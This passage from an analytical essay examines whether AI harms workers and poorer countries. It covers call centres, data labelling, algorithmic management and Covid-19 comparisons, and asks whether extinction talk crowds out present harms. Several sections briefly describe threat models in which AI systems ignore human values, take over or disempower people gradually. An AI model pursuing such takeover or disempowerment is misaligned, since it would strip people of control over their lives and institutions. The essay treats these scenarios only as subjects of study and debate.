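There is better evidence that AI is the cause when freelancers lose work. Clients on online platforms order one job at a time, so they can stop at any time, and researchers can compare orders for different kinds of work before and after ChatGPT appeared. Gmyrek and colleagues cite one such study in which demand collapsed for work that AI could easily replace, especially writing and translation, but grew for some skills that complement AI. In another study, postings for tasks such as writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to manual-intensive work. Freelance translators are therefore one of the better-supported examples of workers losing income to AI. Freelancers also usually get no notice or redundancy pay when clients stop ordering.

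There is much less evidence about wages. In the 2025 Stanford study, employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people rather than by paying them less. So AI may be having little effect on the pay of people who keep their jobs while leaving others without a starting salary. Average wages would not show this because they exclude people without jobs.

### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for effects on less privileged workers, because the work is exposed to AI and much of it is done in middle-income countries. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

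The decline in call-centre employment started in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. This makes a general slump an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't rule out better phone menus, self-service websites or other changes specific to the industry.

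Workers who leave call centres in these countries rarely move up. Among those who find other work, only 10.8 percent reach jobs in technical support, customer success (helping clients get more from a product), or software and data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell 3.7 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). A consultancy quoted there thinks the true drop is closer to 10 percent. Between 30 and 45 percent of contact-centre staff leave in an average year, so an employer can shrink its workforce by a few percent just by replacing fewer of them. This is another reason why AI can reduce employment without a wave of layoffs.

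Contact centres and related office services in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7 percent to 1.68 million. This growth seems to contradict the evidence above, but the figures cover more than telephone work, so they need not conflict with Revelio's count. They also come from an industry press conference, reported in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026), and the industry has an interest in reassuring its customers.

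Another possibility is that the calls that still need a human are moving to cheaper countries. In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg (2026) reported in August that overseas call-centre employment was still growing fast. If a chatbot answers half of a company's calls and the company moves the rest from Ohio to Manila, employment falls worldwide but rises in the Philippines. The growth in Manila would then be weak evidence of whether AI was replacing people.

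J.C. Punongbayan, the Filipino economist who wrote the Straits Times article, adds that hiring might have been stronger without automation. The industry has lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. Punongbayan attributes this partly to the old target being too ambitious, since it would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad could also hold back hiring.

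AI can help workers who keep these jobs. In a 2025 study that Punongbayan cites, customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced agents gained the most. *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next* (Guanzon, 2026) describes outsourcing workers in Davao City who use AI to reply faster, improve their grammar and manage heavy workloads. These workers also have low wages and demanding shifts, and they fear that the same tools will eventually replace them.

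### Labelling data and moderating content

AI companies send much of their data labelling to contractors in low-wage countries. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that Kenyan workers had labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Sama said that this rate also covered other costs, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

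The pay was not unusually low for Nairobi, where the minimum wage for a receptionist was $1.52 an hour at the time. But a wage that looks ordinary for office work may be very poor compensation for spending the day reading about torture.

Filipino workers have had trouble getting paid. In August 2023 the Washington Post interviewed 36 people who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for work they had finished. Many freelancers earned far less than the local minimum wage, which was then between $6 and $10 a day. Like the South African data worker Tasneem, they could not predict how much they would earn each day.

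Content moderators, who remove banned posts from social media, have gone furthest in court. Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. About 185 moderators brought another case in 2023 after losing their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and Sama was the employer. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument and let the cases go ahead. Medical reports filed with the court that December listed diagnoses of post-traumatic stress disorder for more than 140 of the moderators.

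The ruling allowed the workers to sue Meta in Kenya but did not decide whether Meta had wronged them. It still weakened a useful defence for technology companies, which often depend on contractors' staff they don't legally employ.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people do such work or how many are badly treated. In the ILO's *A moment of choice* (2026), Director-General Gilbert Houngbo refers to "significant decent work deficits" in data annotation and cites research from India and Kenya. Several investigations have described low pay and distressing material, so these are unlikely to be isolated cases. But the investigations can't establish what is typical, because reporters look for workers with complaints.

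### Software that sets shifts, pay and dismissals

Managers increasingly use software to choose applicants, schedule shifts, adjust pay and measure performance. According to Houngbo's report, these systems commonly reduce a job to whatever is easy to count. A program that tracks keystrokes would give a low score to an employee who spent the morning calming an angry client by telephone. If the program also sets bonuses, the employee loses money for doing the job well and may never learn why.

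Couriers and drivers who work through apps have the least human management. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on complaints by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic. It found that Uber had violated the drivers' rights under European data-protection law, which restricts decisions made by software alone when they seriously affect people.

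Italy's data-protection authority fined Foodinho, a food delivery company owned by Glovo, €5 million in November 2024. Foodinho's system scored couriers, and those with higher scores got first choice of shifts. The authority had opened its investigation after a courier died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence and the company sent an automatic message closing the dead courier's account.

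A European Union directive adopted in 2024 goes further by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account and by letting workers ask for an explanation. It does not cover most of the world's couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so it is too early to know how well it works.

Much of this software is older than ChatGPT, and some of it is simple. A scheduling program that cuts shifts on quiet afternoons may use only past sales and a weather forecast. A worker whose hours fall from 35 to 22 has the same trouble paying rent whether or not the program counts as AI. Critics such as Hanna and Bender include these harms, but someone who counts only generative AI would leave most of them out.

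### Who is hit hardest?

In rich countries, the measured job losses fall largely on young people trying to enter office work, while manual workers have so far done fairly well. People who call AI risk a luxury concern don't usually have these young people in mind. The Wall Street Journal reported in a September 2026 headline, listed on Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page, that Americans without college degrees were having one of their best job markets in years. A graduate with student debt and no job offer is under economic pressure, but may also have parents to live with and better prospects at 35 than a warehouse worker.

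"White-collar" is a misleading label, though, because it covers receptionists and call-centre agents as well as lawyers. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, forecasts that more than 70 percent of declining American employment over the next decade could be in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs. Most of it would be in office support, sales and transport. Only about one in seven of the workers affected could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. Because this is a projection, and covers other automation and wider economic trends as well as AI, it doesn't show that AI has hurt low-paid workers more so far, but it is a reason to expect that the pattern could change.

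The objection fits the harms other than job loss much better. Data labellers, content moderators and couriers tend to have low pay, insecure work and little say over it, and some moderators have serious psychological injuries. Many of these workers live in middle-income countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. People in the poorest countries appear less often in this evidence, partly because fewer of them are online and fewer researchers have studied them.

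There is better evidence that scheduling software harms warehouse workers who are struggling financially than that AI is eliminating their jobs. The evidence that AI is reducing employment is stronger for recent graduates seeking office jobs.

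## Would workers and poorer countries be spared the larger risks?

If AI killed everyone, rich and poor people would die alike. More than four in five people live outside high-income countries, so most of the dead would be from poorer countries. The claim that AI risk would mainly harm wealthy societies is therefore false for extinction.

A catastrophe that left survivors would probably hurt some groups much more than others. Evidence from Covid-19 suggests that poorer people would often be hit harder, though income was not the only factor. Some researchers also argue that job losses could be an early stage of humanity losing control of AI.

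### Why the same disaster hurts some people more

Disaster researchers split risk into three parts. The hazard is the harmful event, such as a storm or a virus. Exposure is whether people are in its way, and vulnerability is how badly it would hurt them.

Suppose an AI-run cyberattack cuts off the electricity in two cities for a week. In the richer city, hospitals have generators and plenty of fuel, and most families can live on their savings. In the poorer one, a street vendor who sells cold drinks earns nothing all week and has to borrow money for food. The hazard and the exposure are the same, but the vendor is more vulnerable. The attack may barely affect a village without mains electricity.

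Poverty can therefore lower exposure while raising vulnerability, as it does with jobs that AI could take over.

### What happened during Covid-19

Covid-19 is a useful test because almost every country faced the same virus within a few months. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* that 14.83 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have in normal times. That is 2.74 times the number of Covid-19 deaths that countries reported.

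According to the World Health Organization (WHO) figures in *COVID-19 lessons to protect populations against future pandemics*, about 53 percent of the pandemic's excess deaths were in lower-middle-income, 28 percent in upper-middle-income, 14 percent in high-income and 4 percent in low-income countries. These totals show less inequality than they seem to, because high-income countries had a similar share of the world's population.

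The gap is clearer between typical countries. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, a review covering 79 countries, estimated an average of 76 excess deaths per 100,000 people in high-income countries, 133 in lower-middle-income countries and 150 in upper-middle-income countries. The average for lower-middle-income countries could be as low as 75.

Age makes the difference more striking. According to *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults*, people aged 60 and over accounted for 82 percent of the estimated excess deaths. Rich countries have older populations, so other things being equal, they should have had higher death rates. Msemburi and colleagues compare Germany and Iran, which each had about 83 million people. In an ordinary year, almost two and a half times as many people die in Germany as in Iran, so 100,000 extra deaths would be a much larger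 percentage increase in Iran.

The poorest countries appear to have suffered relatively little from the pandemic, but their figures are the least reliable. Only six of the 47 countries in the WHO's Africa region had monthly national death records for that period. In 73 percent of low-income countries, estimated excess deaths were more than ten times the reported number. Young populations probably protected these countries to some extent, but nobody knows by how much.

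Income also does not explain some of the highest death rates. A separate study, *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates*, found that the region of central and eastern Europe and central Asia had the highest rate, and that the worst-hit country was Bulgaria, a member of the European Union. A country's age structure, health care and trust in official advice can matter as much as its wealth.

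Income losses during the pandemic followed poverty more closely. BusinessLIVE's *Extreme poverty set to persist beyond 2030, says World Bank* (2022) reports that the poorest 40 percent lost 4 percent of their income on average, twice the loss of the richest 20 percent. About 70 million more people fell into extreme poverty in 2020. Much of the difference between countries came from what governments could afford to spend. Axios' *Economic shocks will undo years of progress for global poverty* (2022) reports that public spending offset nearly all of the pandemic's effect on poverty in high-income countries, but only a quarter of it in the poorest.

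Some of the damage will last. Malpass (2022), then president of the World Bank, wrote in *Foreword to the Poverty and Shared Prosperity Report* that the poorest people also suffered the largest setbacks in health and schooling. A child who missed two years of lessons may earn less for decades.

If someone used AI to design a pathogen, the result might look much like the Covid-19 pandemic, only worse. The pandemic is a less useful guide to a machine takeover, which could be over too quickly for public spending to matter. But it is hard to believe, after Covid-19, that poorer people would be safer in a global disaster that unfolded over months or years.

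### Six dangers for the Global South

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI itself. The paper, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, describes six ways in which highly capable AI could harm people in the Global South. It defines "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and the "Global South" as a group of more than 130 mostly poorer countries that does not include China or Singapore.

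The first risk is economic. Many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour, for example in factories that export clothes or call centres that serve foreign customers. If machines become cheaper than these workers, companies could bring the work home and automate it. The countries that lost the work would earn less from exports, while most of the profits would go to the countries that build AI. Poorer countries are badly placed to build AI themselves. Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but less than 1 percent of its data-centre capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*. The call-centre figures so far give only mixed support to the prediction that poorer countries will lose this work.

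The second danger is worse wars. A government that sends drones instead of soldiers has fewer deaths to justify to voters, so starting a war becomes politically easier. Autonomous weapons could also let a small group carry out a large attack. If automated systems on both sides misclassified an event, they could exchange several strikes before anyone stepped in. Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had the most armed conflicts for decades. In 2020, Africa had around 31 conflicts that involved a state.

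Abungu and colleagues argue that, contrary to what sceptics claim, armed groups in poor countries will be able to get such weapons, because foreign powers already arm them. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have been accused of sending drones and other arms to the sides in Sudan's civil war. Smugglers and commercial drone makers are other sources, and prices are likely to fall. This is one of the paper's stronger arguments, because it assumes only that the existing arms trade will continue with better weapons.

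Third, AI could help dictators stay in power. A dictator normally depends on police and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may join a coup. Machines that watch dissidents and break up protests would reduce that dependence. Many countries in the Global South have been under military or one-party rule within living memory, and some still lack data-protection laws or courts that can stand up to a president. The paper cites warnings that governments in countries such as Uganda and Zimbabwe already use AI to monitor journalists and opponents. On Bostrom's definition, a dictatorship would be an existential risk if it were worldwide and nobody could ever remove it, but a local one would not.

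The fourth danger is manipulation. In one survey, people in Brazil, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. Abungu and colleagues think that this trust, along with less schooling, could make people easier to mislead. If so, the optimism that makes AI risk look like a rich country's worry also makes people more vulnerable. But people who say they trust AI in a survey may not fall for a particular lie, and the paper's evidence on schooling concerns misinformation about science, not manipulation by AI.

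The fifth is that AI could push aside local cultures, because companies train it mostly on Western text and refine it using the judgments of people who have their own values. One study found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than its predecessor, GPT-3, and attributed the change to human feedback. A Kenyan teacher who relies on such a system might pass on its values without noticing. That would be a loss, though a much smaller one than war or dictatorship.

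The last danger is that AI systems might not follow human values and could cause mass death or even extinction. Local vulnerabilities hardly affect this risk. Some researchers argue that such deaths would be especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor received most of its benefits, and that many communities in the Global South have traditions of caring for future generations, which extinction would wipe out.

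Abungu and colleagues give no probabilities for these dangers, so their paper can't show which is greatest. They do explain why poorer countries should try to influence AI while companies are still developing it, when governments have more chance of succeeding. Once a system is available online, people can get around a national ban with a virtual private network, and the data centres that run the system may be abroad.

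### The case for worrying about the present instead

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Singh and Vale also begin with unequal vulnerability, but they conclude that present and near-future dangers deserve more concern. They point to autonomous weapons that a United Nations panel reported in Libya in 2021, chatbots threatening call-centre jobs in the Philippines, and mining and electronic waste in countries with weak environmental protection.

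Singh and Vale also use one of Bostrom's own categories to challenge the usual picture of existential risk. Bostrom counts it as a catastrophe if humanity develops advanced technology in a way that is dismally and permanently flawed. Singh and Vale say that avoiding a hostile superintelligence but leaving vulnerable people in misery, amid ecological collapse, should probably count too.

The essay is persuasive about who is vulnerable but less so about the scale of the dangers. Singh and Vale describe the present dangers as being as large as the predicted ones without estimating either. They warned that chatbots would probably leave large parts of local populations without an income, but the Philippine contact-centre industry was still adding workers in 2025. If the industry did collapse, it would be a disaster for many families, but the country could recover, which would be impossible after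 human extinction.

Much of the disagreement with the CIGI paper is about how fast AI will improve. Singh and Vale call an AI apocalypse "far-off" in an essay whose latest sources date from 2021, when chatbots were far weaker. Abungu and colleagues expected highly capable systems within five to ten years. Both lists of dangers include autonomous weapons and the loss of office work done for foreign clients. If powerful systems are only a few years away, a Filipino official preparing for the near future and one preparing for highly capable AI would face many of the same problems.

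### How losing work could become losing control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system rebelled and each did roughly what its owner asked.

Companies and governments serve ordinary people partly because people can put pressure on them by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. But companies also need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of output. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people is much of the reason institutions keep serving them. It is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

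If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs, a company that keeps its human staff will have higher costs than its rivals and start losing customers. Even a kind employer will then be under pressure to automate. Young people may also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which would leave fewer skilled workers and give employers another reason to use machines.

As wages shrink, households have less to spend, so companies earn less by making things that ordinary families want and more by supplying other companies and the owners of AI. Boycotts have less effect when the people boycotting have little money, as do strikes when software can do the strikers' work.

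Governments' incentives change for similar reasons. Suppose a state spends $10,000 on a child's schooling and later collects an extra $40,000 in tax because the child has a better job. The state gains $30,000. If AI does the job instead, the extra tax might be only $2,000, and the state loses $8,000. It might still fund the schooling, out of principle or because voters insist, but it has lost a financial reason to do so.

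Besides its economic effects, AI could make it easier for governments to use force against their people. Automated armies and police would not refuse orders as people can, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

People could use the state to protect their incomes, for example by taxing AI companies to fund a basic income for everyone. Kulveit and colleagues include taxes on AI revenue among their proposals, but they warn that if citizens live on government payments and the government is funded by taxes on AI, citizens will depend on the state much more than it depends on them. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend some of that money lobbying against such taxes.

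In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have little influence over what happens. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until many can't afford food or heating even as the economy booms. Extinction could follow if this became permanent and spread everywhere. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

Workers who live on their wages would be among the first to lose influence in this scenario, well before people who own land or shares. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford to survive. It concludes that much of the remedy would be to manage how society adopts AI and make sure people's basic needs are met. Protecting laid-off workers' incomes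 would then also reduce a catastrophic risk, at least for as long as the state kept paying.

Current job losses are too small to show that this process is well under way. The argument depends on AI eventually replacing most human work, including the work people move into after losing their jobs. If employers still need people for large areas of work, workers will keep some of their bargaining power.

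### The intelligence curse

*The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". One explanation is that rulers who get their money from these resources have less reason to educate people or keep them content. Drago and Laine fear that AI will give governments and companies the same kind of income, but without running out as oil eventually does.

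*The Intelligence Curse* describes a process in which employers first stop hiring beginners, then lay off staff in waves, from the lowest ranks up. The recent fall in openings for young American office workers fits the first step, but a hiring freeze doesn't necessarily lead to layoffs.

Drago and Laine suggest that a clearer sign would be a change in where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on company profits made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By their figures, oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies and their business customers rose towards oil's share in those two countries while taxes on wages shrank, governments would depend much less on workers.

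Researchers disagree about whether wealth would protect the rich. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier version of part of Drago and Laine's series, argues that AI able to replace human labour would entrench those who already have power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge for the opposite view. He points out that England's landed aristocrats lost ground to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out far ahead. If the first view is right, people with large fortunes might escape the larger risks, but workers would not. If Millidge is right, even the rich might not escape, so neither view gives workers a reason to think they would be spared.

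### Smaller harms that add up

Job losses are only one of the present harms that might contribute to a catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) made a broader case a few months before the release of ChatGPT. A risk factor here may not be able to destroy humanity by itself, but it makes another disaster more likely or harder to deal with. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

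They traced several such paths from AI that already existed. Social media companies use AI to recommend posts, and those recommendations can spread false claims about vaccines, making the next pandemic harder to control. A race between countries to build better AI could tempt developers to cut corners on safety. Surveillance software could help a repressive government stay in power. None of this requires a machine as intelligent as a person. The paper shows how these links could work but does not measure how strong they are.

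*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative risk, separate harms weaken the systems people rely on until those systems can't withstand a shock they could once have survived.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and plans for a basic income have fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Fake videos have left people unsure what to believe, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people no longer trust their leaders or one another enough to organise a recovery. Some of the regional conflicts that follow turn into larger wars.

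Kasirzadeh offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread, as Covid-19 did. That makes a global collapse easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, since survivors might rebuild, as people did after earlier disasters.

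If harms do accumulate in this way, the split between present harms and existential risks is partly artificial. A factory town with mass unemployment and no trusted source of news would suffer now and be less able to cope with the next shock. But Kasirzadeh herself says that some social risks have no existential implications, and an unfair fine or a stolen wage matters even if it never leads to anything larger.

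### Would people resist in time?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide without serious opposition towards disaster as each problem makes the others worse. Real people, he argues, notice what is happening, organise and fight over it. Their expectations alone can change events, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail all withdraw their money and cause the failure.

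Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they think competition will defeat much of it. A country that limits AI may fall behind one that doesn't, and a company that keeps its workers may go bankrupt. Jedlička has identified a real gap, because neither scenario includes an estimate of how strong the opposition would be. Still, opposition wouldn't necessarily win. He also expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social upheaval before the technology arrives.

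Whether workers are spared the larger risks may depend on when they act. Dockworkers who strike while ports still need them can win a say in how companies use machines. Once the cranes are automated, they can still march and vote, but a strike will no longer stop ships from being unloaded.

### Are votes and property enough?

Voting might protect people even after their labour is no longer needed. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments give them pensions and health care, partly because so many of them vote. But the comparison is limited, because pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves, and no democracy has yet had to survive in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed.

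Property rights might also help, since a family with shares in AI companies could grow richer even as its wages disappeared. But people who can't cover next month's rent seldom own many shares, so this protection is weakest for workers under economic pressure. It also depends on courts and police continuing to respect the property of people with little power.

Countries that rely on oil income are the closest thing to a real test, and their experience varies widely. Norway became a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it has saved much of the income in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not.

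Dictatorships differ as well. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year. Both were very poor around 1970, and each then had one ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt.

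These cases show that governments can look after people whose taxes they don't need. Drago accepts this, and told the Limitless Podcast that powerful people won't necessarily stop caring when they lose the incentive to. But he and Laine doubt that Oman's path would work with advanced AI, because a ruler with good enough surveillance and autonomous weapons would have less reason to fear a revolt. Strong democratic institutions would then be the main protection, and many poorer countries lack them.

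Even a country with good institutions can share out only the money it receives. Norway could tax its oil because the oil was in Norwegian waters. If American and Chinese companies earned most of the profits from AI, Kenya could hold fair elections and still have very little AI income to share among people who had lost their jobs.

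## Does talk of extinction take attention or money from present harms?

Job losses may be an early stage of losing control of AI, but people who work on the two problems can still compete for the same grants, news coverage and parliamentary time. The crowding-out claim is that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from present harms such as job losses.

Talk of extinction does not seem to make individuals worry less about present harms, at least in the short run. The wave of warnings in 2023 does not seem to have pushed present harms aside in public debate either, although the data are weak and barely cover workers. The evidence for displacement is strongest for institutions. Some governments have put catastrophic risks ahead of present harms, and far more of the philanthropic money for AI goes to catastrophic risks than to present harms. It is much harder to show that workers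 would otherwise have got that money or attention.

### Individual worry

If talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, people who have just read about extinction should be less concerned about those harms than similar people who haven't. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

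Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style consistent across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

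The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
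| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment corrects for running many tests, which matters here because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

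Six of the seven effects are positive, meaning that reading about extinction if anything raised concern about immediate harms, but only one of the six is statistically convincing. The seventh, the May result for impact, is negative. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though this effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

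That drop did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The published June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so a fall of up to about 0.2 points is still possible, but one as large as May's 0.42 is unlikely.

In the June experiment, participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they expected both to have about the same impact. This is odd, because an existential harm would be a catastrophe for humanity, so people may not use a ten-point scale for "impact" very literally.

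A short survey experiment with five headlines can't show what months of coverage do. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate both highly without having to choose between them. Such ratings would also miss a shift in attention that leaves worry unchanged, as happened with climate change during Covid-19. The participants lived in two rich countries, and the published results don't separate rich people from poor ones. They also don't show how editors, foundations or members of parliament would divide a fixed number of pages, dollars or hours.

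### Public debate

If talk of extinction took attention from present harms, the evidence would be a fall in searches about those harms, news coverage of them or support for people campaigning on them, or slower growth than there would have been without the extinction warnings. Slower growth is hard to check because ChatGPT was raising interest in almost everything about AI at the same time.

Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis from late 2023 that tried to test whether talk of extinction takes attention or money from present harms. Its author compared indicators from before and after spring 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. These included Google searches, the Twitter followings of critics such as Emily Bender, grants to organisations working on present harms, and new policies.

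Raw search interest in "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" was higher in the months after the spring than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the spring, while interest in lethal autonomous weapons was lower. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, gained Twitter followers in sudden jumps around that time or soon after.

The author also used a statistical model to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. Searches for ten of the 14 topics showed no clear effect. Extinction talk seemed to raise searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. It seemed to lower searches for "AI ethics" by 0.1 standard deviations and searches for "copyright" by 0.3, roughly the drop from an average week to one in the 38th percentile.

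The two gains were for a critic and a campaign group, and the two losses were for subjects. This may mean that a public quarrel leads people to look up the critics without making them more curious about the harms. Copyright, which had the clearest loss, was also the topic most closely tied to people's income, since it matters to illustrators and writers whose work AI companies use. None of the 14 topics concerned layoffs, scheduling software or data labelling.

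A serious weakness of the model is that it assumes no outside event affects interest in both extinction and present harms. A televised Senate hearing on AI, for example, could lead some viewers to search for extinction and others to search for bias, and the model would wrongly attribute the extra interest in bias to talk of extinction. The data also cover only a few months after the warnings, and Google searches show what people are curious about but don't show what they want done.

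The author worked in AI governance and described their own views as closer to those of people who focus on extinction, so they may have had a stake in finding that talk of extinction did not distract from present harms. They disclosed this, called each strand of evidence weak, and reported the copyright result, which went against their conclusion. The analysis is enough to cast doubt on the idea that extinction talk silenced its critics in 2023, but whether it drew any attention away from workers is still unknown.

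### The distraction argument, step by step

For institutions, the claim needs evidence that a particular funder, government or legislature did less about present harms because of extinction talk. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument that critics usually make. It lists four effects of extinction talk, and then infers from them that such talk distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues question each of the effects:

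- Extinction talk is supposed to bring hype and investment to AI. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.
- It is supposed to let technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves. Executives are certainly prominent, but they were so in other industries too, and tobacco and energy companies usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues put the executives' influence down to existing wealth and power, and think that fear of extinction strengthens the case for regulating companies now.
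- Companies are supposed to use it to steer discussion towards the future. Here Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from the company's Gemini model unacceptable and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. That second example is weak, because a company could talk freely about distant dangers while keeping its own employees quiet about specific ones.
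- Politicians are supposed to respond by writing laws for future systems. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom did the reverse in 2024, signing several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoing one on catastrophic risk.

Even if all four effects were real, talk of extinction would not necessarily distract from present harms, because attention to one danger can spread to others and a rule made for present systems can also reduce future risks. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might want companies to clean up their training data first, while someone worried about extinction might think that would achieve little.

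This reconstruction makes critics prove more than they need to. They would have a good argument if they could show only that extinction talk takes up legislators' time, without the claims about hype or executives. Finding no evidence of an effect also does not establish that there is none, and the examples of lawmaking are all American. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. The paper also uses the search analysis as evidence, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

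### The critics' best case

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that investigates automated decision-making, makes a more direct argument that doesn't depend on a theory about hype. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, accept that work on near risks and work on distant risks could in theory support each other. They think this stops being true once funders compare risks by expected value (the severity of an outcome multiplied by its probability), because even a 1 percent chance of losing all future generations then outweighs any harm to people alive now.

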